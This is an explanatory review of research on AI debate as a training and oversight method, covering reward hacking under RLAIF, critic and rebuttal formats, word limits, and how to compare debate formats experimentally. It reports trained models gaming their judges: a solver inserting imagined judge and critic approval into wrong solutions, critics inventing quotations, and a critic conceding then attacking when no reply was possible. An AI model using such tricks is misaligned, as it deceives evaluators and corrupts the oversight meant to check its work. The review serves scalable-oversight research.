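In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking happens when the model in training learns to exploit the judge's systematic errors, so that its reward rises without the intended improvement in its work. Kenton and colleagues detect it by checking whether the judge's verdicts become less correlated with the truth as training goes on. Their measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

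MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts and *FN* the number it rejects. *TN* is the number of wrong solutions it rejects and *FP* the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose a judge reads 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct.

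| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Fooled by the solver | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Fooled by a critic | 20 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 49% | 0.28 |

In the second row, the solver's reward has gone up because the judge now accepts 93 solutions instead of 69. The judge is still right 75% of the time, but a judge that accepted everything would be right 70% of the time. MCC shows more clearly that the judge has become worse, and it falls whether the judge has become too lenient or too harsh.

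### What the critic changed

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The baseline has no critic, so the judge sees only the solution. The other two formats add a critique, and one of them also adds a rebuttal from the solver. A single model plays both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each. The judge votes eight times. The solver's reward is its share of the votes and the critic's is the remainder, so if six votes go to the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first speech. The later speeches are there to make the reward more accurate, so the main question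 is whether training with them produces a better solver.

| What determines the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the format with a critic has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because the estimate treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

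The paper focuses more on what happened after the peak. With the solution alone, reward kept rising while accuracy and MCC fell. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and MCC held up for much longer. On a task without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked, so a method that must be stopped at the right moment is of little use. However, the critic slowed training, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

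The transcripts show how the solver fooled the judge when there was no critic. The solver began adding comments to its solutions that imitated the judge or an approving opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did at 60%. In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to the top of a pile during the day, a secretary types from the top, and the solver must count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch. The solver wrongly assumed that the last letter would always be the first one typed, then added notes in which an imagined critic and judge approved of the reasoning. The real judge accepted the solution. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

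Showing the judge a second solution without a rebuttal did not prevent the solver from hacking the judge. In a preliminary test, the judge saw two independent solutions to each problem and picked the better one. The solver hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge who read one solution at a time. Both solutions could use the same tricks, and neither included criticism of the other.

### When did the rebuttal help?

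With the standard judge, adding a rebuttal after the critique brought no advantage. Kenton and colleagues explain that the critique had already kept the judge reliable, so a third speech could improve little. Later speeches also rarely changed accuracy in the prompted experiments.

They then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Now each speech added to the solution, up to the full three speeches, made MCC more stable and the solver more accurate. With a rebuttal, the solver trained under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the solver trained under the standard judge with a critique.

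This is the clearest sign so far that a later speech can improve the result. For each problem, the program picks one speech at random to train. The three-speech format produced better solutions even though only about a third of its examples directly trained the opening solution, compared with half in the two-speech format.

However, the rebuttal both added a speech and moved the last word from the critic to the solver. With two speeches and the weakened judge, the critic had learned to bluff. It made up quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Any reply might have made those bluffs less effective, whatever it contained. In addition, only the judge in the three-speech format was told to ignore who spoke last.

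The rebuttals were unimpressive. The solver learned to use bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. In one of the better examples, the critic asked the judge to look closely at a calculation but named no error in it. The solver answered that the calculation was standard and explained what followed from it, and the judge correctly accepted the solution.

A weaker judge doesn't always gain more from debate, either. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate between untrained models beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by restricting how it reasoned while keeping the same underlying model, so it may still have known enough mathematics to follow a good rebuttal, while a much smaller model might not.

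### Word limits during training

Kenton and colleagues stated the limit on critiques and rebuttals (50, 100 or 150 words) in the prompt and subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the number of extra words. A critic can therefore gain by exceeding the limit if the extra words raise its reward by more than the penalty. For example, if the penalty were 0.002 per extra word, a critic that ran 50 words over would lose 0.1. Each of the judge's eight votes is worth 0.125, so winning one more vote would outweigh the penalty. The limit did not apply to the critic's hidden reasoning, so the critic could search for an error at length and then report it briefly.

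In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias. In a separate post about the study, they report that the solver's accuracy collapsed during training. More than tripling the length of speeches had made no large difference to accuracy in prompted debates with human judges, but in these training runs the limit determined whether the method worked at all.

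The choice among the three limits seems to have mattered much less. The main comparison pooled one run at each limit with a fourth run that used a different prompt for the critic. Kenton and colleagues checked the runs separately and found similar training curves and peak accuracies, but they don't report the accuracy for each limit. With one run per limit, a difference of a point or so would be hard to tell from chance, especially since the debate runs varied about as much as repeated runs of the baseline. The critic did become more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated the game, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable. Nobody has tested where between 150 words and no limit the training starts to fail.

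The word limit on the critic's side also compensates for speaking order. The critic can tailor its attack to a solution it has already read, while the solver has to prepare for any attack. Kenton and colleagues think this gave the critic its advantage. Irving and colleagues had suggested giving bonus points to a disadvantaged side, which has a similar effect.

Word limits may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. One critique, written under the 100-word limit, refuted a solution by showing that its supposed minimum was at a point the variables could never reach. That mistake can be explained in a sentence or two. A flaw that appears only when several steps are combined might need more space, and the judge could then accept a wrong solution that a longer critique would have exposed. Kenton and colleagues say that the limits restrict the critic's clarity and nuance, and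 they would prefer to balance the game in a way that doesn't.

A longer critique would not necessarily have been more honest. In another test, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed them.

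### Debaters trained to defend assigned answers

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, describes training in a symmetrical format. Two copies of Llama 3 8B defended opposing answers about a *QuALITY* story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters spoke simultaneously and gave two speeches each. The judge saw them in random order. The prompts asked for concise speeches but set no word limit.

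The training method, a version of direct preference optimization, teaches a model to prefer the better of two responses. At each turn, the debater in training wrote two speeches for the same side. The program played out the debate from each one and recorded how confident the judge was in that side at the end. Because an opening speech was scored on the exchange that followed as well as on its own content, training favored openings that would hold up against a reply.

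Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during this training. The trained debaters also quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, either because they used evidence better or because they wrote more. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent won more often too, but the judge became no more accurate.

But the judge was just as accurate when the debaters were trained to give only one speech each. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants' cases side by side, each written without sight of the other. The judge's accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for debate. They conclude that either the debaters did not meaningfully refute each other or the judge did not benefit from the refutations. Their debaters were small models, and two cycles of training may have been too few to teach good rebuttals.

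Earlier in this project, the NYU Alignment Research Group had trained debaters for a single simultaneous round. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill, but it also rose in comparison formats where the models had not been trained against an opponent. The untrained models were so wordy that they often ran out of space before reaching their main argument. Fine-tuning on about 100 debates between people made them noticeably briefer, so training can shorten speeches as well as lengthen them.

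### Critics that learned to exploit the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent 2026 experiment in which a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters learned to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions. The solver became more accurate, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. But the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, became much less reliable because it increasingly rejected correct solutions.

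The problem appeared in debates with four speeches, where the critic spoke second and last. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In many debates it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then declared it wrong in its final speech, when the solver could no longer respond. The researchers attribute this to the format, in which the critic gained only when the judge rejected the solution and always spoke last. They suggest that both sides could write their final statements simultaneously.

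An untrained debater would be unlikely to find this strategy, since its prompt gives it no reason to concede in one speech and attack in the next. The experiment had only one training run per format, so it can't show how often a critic would learn to do this. But it shows that an extra round can make the judge worse if the round ends with an attack the other debater can't answer.

### Adding rounds without training

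Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection in 2026 to estimate what training would favour. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model estimated the probability that the solution was correct after reading each possible exchange. The researchers then calculated which solutions would rank highest if the solver, the critic or both could choose their best speeches.

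Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution a 90% chance of being right and a correct solution an 80% chance. Selection picks the wrong one. If a critique lowers the wrong solution to 30% and the correct one only to 70%, selection picks the correct one. This method scores solutions against actual criticism, unlike a method that scores each speech against a stock reply.

The test covered 28 problems from three areas. Without a critic, selecting the programs the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and grid puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs, where it made the judge accept more incorrect ones.

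Arcadia Alignment also checked whether the benefit came only from the extra computation. They allowed a solver with no opponent to think for as long as the longest full exchange. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on formal proofs.

The benefit of rebuttals is compatible with the finding by Elasky and colleagues that later speeches hardly ever changed the verdict, because selection can respond to differences too small to change a verdict. If a rebuttal raises the judge's score for one accepted solution from 85% to 95% and leaves another at 90%, the judge still accepts both, but best-of-N now picks the first. Training with graded rewards can also use such differences.

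Findings differ more sharply on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that choosing the strongest critiques helped barely more than using ordinary ones. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that best-of-N starts afresh on every problem, while a solver in training can reuse a trick from one problem on the next, and a fixed critic may never learn to expose it. Arcadia Alignment's sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

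### Does the format explain the different outcomes?

| Experiment | Speeches | Last to speak | Limit on later speeches | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, critique | 2 | Critic | 50 to 150 words | Reliable for much longer than without a critic |
| Kenton and colleagues, rebuttal | 3 | Solver | 50 to 150 words | Most reliable format with the weakened judge |
| Concurrent Qwen experiment | 4 | Critic | 768 tokens | Rejected many correct solutions |
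| Arnesen and colleagues | 4 | Nobody | None in the prompts | 4 points more accurate |

Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' two-speech format, and the judge remained fairly reliable. That critic had one short speech, while the Qwen critic had two, each with room for roughly 550 words, so it could repeat its attack and reverse its position. Length is plausibly part of the difference, given what happened when Kenton and colleagues removed their length limit.

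The problems also differed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that only reports real errors can win at most 10% of the time, and it has to deceive the judge to win more. If 73% are correct, an honest critic can win up to 27% of the time. The critic therefore has more to gain from lying on an easy dataset, whatever the format. The Qwen experiment also used a different judge, although the same decline occurred more slowly with a stronger one.

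The symmetrical format may have protected Arnesen and colleagues' judge. If both debaters learn to write in an overconfident tone, both answers get the same boost and the effect on the judge should roughly cancel out. When only a critic attacks solutions, a trick that works for critics pushes every verdict towards rejection. But Arnesen and colleagues' debaters also argued about a story hidden from the judge, used verified quotes and had much less training, so the format is only one possible explanation.

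The experiments also measured success differently. Arnesen and colleagues wanted an accurate judge, while the others mainly wanted an accurate solver, and one can improve without the other. In the Qwen experiment, the solver kept improving even as the judge rejected more correct solutions. This is possible because training compares several solutions to the same problem. If a harsh judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get a higher average reward. Letting the critic speak last could therefore be acceptable for training a solver but a poor choice when a person has to rely on the judge's verdict.

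## Why do most published studies use a single format?

Most debate studies use one format, test one or two variations, and spend the rest of their budget on other questions, such as whether debate beats consultancy. Researchers who explain their choice of format mostly cite pilots and earlier results. Cost is a good explanation for studies with human judges, but a weaker one when models write and judge the debates.

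### The formats researchers chose

| Study | Rounds | Speaking style | Length of a speech | Quotations | Order control | Format choices varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, second 2022 experiment | 2 | Simultaneous | No limit stated | Optional snippets | None described | Rounds |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Judge decides | Simultaneous openings, then sequential | 750 characters | 250 characters | Answers assigned to seats at random | None |
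| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | Simultaneous | 70 to 150 words | No separate limit | Both orders for model judges, random order for people | Rounds, length, use of quotations |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | Simultaneous | 150 words, in the prompt only | No separate limit | Both answer orders for most questions | Rounds, speaking style, answer order |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | 2 | Simultaneous | No limit in the prompts | Verified quotes | Random display order | Rounds |
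| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | Both | About 200 words | No hidden text | Speeches swapped if simultaneous, opener alternated if sequential | Speaking style |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 3 | Simultaneous | 100 words | No hidden text | Speeches swapped | None (judges varied instead) |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | 1 or 1.5 | Sequential | 50, 100 or 150 words after the solution | No hidden text | Solver always opens | Rebuttal, length |

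Later papers sometimes describe these formats incorrectly. In 2025, Carro and colleagues listed the experiment by Michael and colleagues among simultaneous debates in which researchers swap the speeches. Only the opening statements in that experiment were simultaneous, so the researchers could not have swapped the later speeches. A reader who relied on the list might attribute the experiment's 84% accuracy to simultaneous debate, although its format was largely sequential.

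### The reasons researchers give

Three rounds became a common choice partly because one team adopted another's setup. Khan and colleagues chose three as the fewest that allowed both criticism and a defence, based on how the debates read rather than on accuracy. Kenton and colleagues then used the same setup and prompts wherever they could, including three rounds as the default. They left out the version in which the judge asks questions because Khan's team had found that it didn't help.

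Michael and colleagues based their format on pilots. They made the openings simultaneous so that neither side could frame the dispute first, and so that a dishonest debater had to invent a story without seeing the honest debater's opening. They made later speeches sequential because that made the argument easier for a judge to follow. In early pilots, the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. Honest debaters often stopped too soon because they overestimated how convincing their case was, so the researchers let the judge decide when to end the debate. They set the penalty for another round low enough that a judge who was 90% sure would gain from continuing if the round raised their confidence to 92%.

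The judges still ended some debates too early. In response, Khan's team fixed the number of rounds, while Michael and colleagues recommended leaving the number open in future experiments, so that debaters always argue as if the opponent might reply again.

In 2026, Carro and colleagues avoided sequential debate because of their 2025 result on second speakers. They chose 100 words per speech, half the length they had used in 2025, to hold the attention of human judges. In the 2025 study, a model did all the judging.

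### Likely reasons that researchers don't state

Most of these teams were studying something other than the format. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked whether debate helps people with strong prior views assess claims about COVID-19. They compared debate with consultancy, and model judges with and without an assigned persona. Debate made the human judges more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Testing three word limits as well would have split the participants into smaller groups without helping to answer the research question.

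Carro and colleagues showed the same priority in their 2026 experiments. They generated 200 debates in one format and collected more than 75,000 verdicts from model judges. They used the verdicts to compare judges, ways of giving a judge prior beliefs, and panels of three to seven members, although they could have collected some of them on debates in other formats.

Each new format also needs its own instructions, and small changes in wording can affect a debate. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant's prompt, the consultant conceded on an extra 3% of the questions. Some improvements that worked for Claude models failed for GPT models. Kenton and colleagues had to replace the word "quote" with "passage" because their debaters were quoting only what characters in the text had said. A team that has spent weeks getting one format to work therefore has a reason not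 to start again with others.

Human participants need time to learn a format as well. Khan and colleagues spent five weeks on practice experiments before their main one, and Michael and colleagues held regular feedback sessions. Changing conditions partway through a study can also make its results harder to interpret. Michael and colleagues collected data from February to August 2023 but added consultancy only in June and the GPT-4 debaters in July, by which time some participants had changed. They then had to check whether having different judges explained debate's lead over consultancy. The lead remained significant, but only just (*p* = 0.049).

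### What would a full comparison cost?

Suppose a researcher wants to compare one, two, three and four rounds, simultaneous and sequential speaking, and limits of 75, 150 and 300 words, with either side going first. Testing every combination takes

4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 conditions.

Khan and colleagues had 200 questions that suited human judges. People remember stories, so the researchers couldn't reuse a question in a later experiment. Splitting the questions across the 48 conditions would leave about four per condition. At 75% accuracy, the standard error would then be about 22 percentage points, which is too large for a useful comparison.

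Judges' time limits these experiments more than the number of questions does, because different people can judge the same question in different formats. Khan's team did this in their final experiment, where each of the 47 questions appeared in all four protocols. Collecting 128 judgements in each of the 48 conditions would take 6,144 judgements. That is nearly as many as the 6,476 that Khan's team collected over their whole project, which took more than a thousand hours of judging.

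Other studies with people would have had even less data per condition. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 participants who each judged one debate, which would leave about 11 people per condition. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results, and their 154 debates between people would come to about three per condition.

The cost is easier to justify when models do all the work. Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million model calls across nine tasks with 128 questions each. Running all 48 conditions on the same tasks would average 2.5 rounds, or five speeches, per debate. With best-of-4 selection, each speech takes four calls to write candidates and one to choose between them. Four judges add four more calls, so a debate needs about 29. The total is

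29 × 9 × 128 × 48 ≈ 1.6 million calls,

or about a third of what the team spent. Cost alone therefore doesn't explain why they tested so few combinations.

The estimate depends heavily on how many drafts the debaters write for each speech. With the best-of-16 method used by Khan and colleagues, an average debate in this comparison would need 240 draft speeches, and 48 conditions with 400 questions each would need 4.6 million. That team was already saving money by stopping one tournament after four rounds of matches instead of five, because they thought a fifth would be a poor use of API credits (prepaid access to the models).

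### The case for keeping one format

A shared format makes it easier to compare studies. Because Kenton and colleagues kept most of Khan's setup, they could test whether Khan's results held for other models and tasks. Debate again beat consultancy, but more persuasive debaters improved the judge's accuracy less than they had in Khan's experiments. If Kenton's team had also changed the number of rounds and the word limit, it would be harder to tell whether the new tasks and models caused this difference.

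Choosing the format in advance also prevents researchers from trying many and publishing only the best. Suppose all 48 formats have a true accuracy of 75%, and a researcher tests each one on a separate set of 128 questions. The highest score will typically be about 84% by luck alone. A paper that reported only that format would overstate its accuracy by about nine points.

The early null results on rounds and speaking style gave researchers another reason to study variables other than format. A team with a limited budget could reasonably think that a harder task or a different kind of judge was more likely to reveal something new.

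### What changing one thing at a time can miss

Many researchers start from a standard format and change one choice at a time. In the comparison above, this would test eight of the 48 combinations: the standard format, three other numbers of rounds, one other speaking style, two other word limits and one other order. The results would show the effect of each change to the standard format, but not whether that effect depends on the other choices, which is called an interaction.

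Kenton and colleagues tested six changes one at a time, including two to the judge's prompt. Six choices with two options each make 64 combinations, and they ran seven. They compared sequential and simultaneous debates over three rounds, then shortened only the simultaneous debates to one round. Any advantage from speaking second should be largest in a one-round sequential debate, which they didn't test.

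A few experiments have varied more than one format choice. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran simultaneous and sequential debates with two and four rounds. The effect of the extra rounds on their agent score difference was 0.061 higher in simultaneous debates than in sequential ones, which is small enough to be noise.

Parrish and colleagues tested all eight combinations of three choices in their second 2022 experiment: whether judges saw arguments, whether they had seen the counter-arguments or only the openings, and how strongly the scoring encouraged them to abstain. They looked for interactions and found none, but with only 16 judges they could have missed any interaction that wasn't large. They also didn't vary speaking style or word limits.

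A null result can also stop holding when the models change, so treating it as settled can mean missing a later difference. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 argued. A few months later, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection, and human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy. The formats also differed, so the newer debaters may not fully explain the change.

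Researchers have said that their own null results might not hold for other models. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4 debaters didn't help the weaker Claude 2 when no text was hidden, and recommended repeating the test with the next generation of models. Kenton and colleagues warned that extra rounds might start to help once models were trained to debate. A rebuttal later did help in the 2026 training runs with a weakened judge.

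### Testing a fraction of the combinations

A fractional factorial design tests only some of the combinations, chosen so that each option appears equally often with each of the others. This can save a lot of work, but testing too few combinations can give a wrong answer.

Suppose an experimenter varies the number of rounds, the speaking style and the word limit, with two options each. Suppose also that extra rounds help when speeches are short but hurt when they are long, because the judge loses track, and that speaking style has no effect. The fractional design tests four of the eight combinations.

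| Rounds | Speaking style | Word limit | True accuracy | In the half design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simultaneous | 100 | 70% | No |
| 1 | Simultaneous | 300 | 74% | Yes |
| 3 | Simultaneous | 100 | 76% | Yes |
| 3 | Simultaneous | 300 | 68% | No |
| 1 | Sequential | 100 | 70% | Yes |
| 1 | Sequential | 300 | 74% | No |
| 3 | Sequential | 100 | 76% | No |
| 3 | Sequential | 300 | 68% | Yes |

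An experimenter who changes one thing at a time might start with three rounds, simultaneous speaking and a 100-word limit, which gives 76% accuracy. Cutting the debate to one round lowers accuracy by 6 points, and raising the limit to 300 words lowers it by 8. Adding these effects predicts 62% accuracy for one round with a 300-word limit, but the true figure is 74%.

The half design has a different flaw, which is that it can't separate the effect of speaking style from the interaction between rounds and length. Its two simultaneous formats average 75% and its two sequential formats average 69%, but this gap arises because the simultaneous formats happen to combine rounds and word limits that work well together, while the sequential formats combine ones that work badly. Running the other four combinations would reveal the mistake, because sequential debate would appear to be 6 points better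 in those.

Testing only a fraction of the combinations is safer when there are more choices to vary. Adding speaking order and a quote budget gives five choices and 32 combinations. With a well-chosen set of 16, researchers can estimate the average effect of each choice and the interaction between any two, provided that interactions among three or more are negligible.

This design also uses each debate more efficiently. Suppose the budget allows 768 debates on different questions, and accuracy is around 75%. Changing five choices one at a time takes six conditions of 128 debates, and each comparison has a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points. This design instead has 16 conditions of 48 debates. Every comparison uses all 768, with 384 on each side, so the standard error falls to about 3.1 points. Interactions are harder to measure, because the standard error for the difference between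 two effects, such as the effect of the number of rounds when speeches are short and when they are long, is about 6.3 points. Halving it would take four times as many debates.

### Drawing the format at random

The experimenter can have a program randomly choose the number of rounds, speaking style, word limit and order for each debate, instead of choosing a set of combinations in advance. With 960 debates, each of the 48 formats would appear only about 20 times, far too few to judge any format alone. But about 480 debates would use each speaking style, 320 each word limit and 240 each number of rounds. The standard error would be about 2.8 points when comparing the speaking styles and 4 points when comparing two numbers of rounds.

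Khan and colleagues collected about that many verdicts (953) in their final human experiment. Those verdicts covered only 47 questions, though, so the estimates would be less precise than these figures.

Random drawing also lets the experimenter test a range instead of a few fixed values. The program could pick any word limit from 50 to 300, and the experimenter could look for the point where accuracy starts to fall. The debaters' instructions would have to change with the draw, and human judges might find a new format every time tiring. The experimenter could give each judge only one format, but then differences between judges would add noise to the comparison.

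### Reporting one result in many formats

A team that mainly wants to know whether debate beats consultancy can run the comparison in, say, 12 formats that other researchers would consider reasonable and publish all 12 results, without measuring the effect of every format choice. If debate wins in nearly all of them, the conclusion doesn't depend on an arbitrary word limit.

The team should expect a few reversals even if the format makes no difference. Suppose debate is 5 points better in every format, and the team tests each method on 100 separate questions per format. The standard error of each difference is about 6 points, so consultancy will score higher in two or three of the 12 formats by chance. The team should compare the number of reversals with this expected number before concluding that format matters.

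Khan and colleagues came close to this kind of report with their human experiments. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they changed the debater model, the prompts, the selection method and the word limits, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both. But they often changed several things at once and used new questions each time, so the results support ranking debate above consultancy but don't show which changes affected accuracy.

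Researchers could also screen many formats with model judges and then test only the two or three most promising with people. This would cost much less, but it assumes that people and models respond to a format in similar ways, which may not be true. Khan and colleagues found that two of their weaker debaters were 139 Elo points apart with model judges but produced very similar results with human judges.
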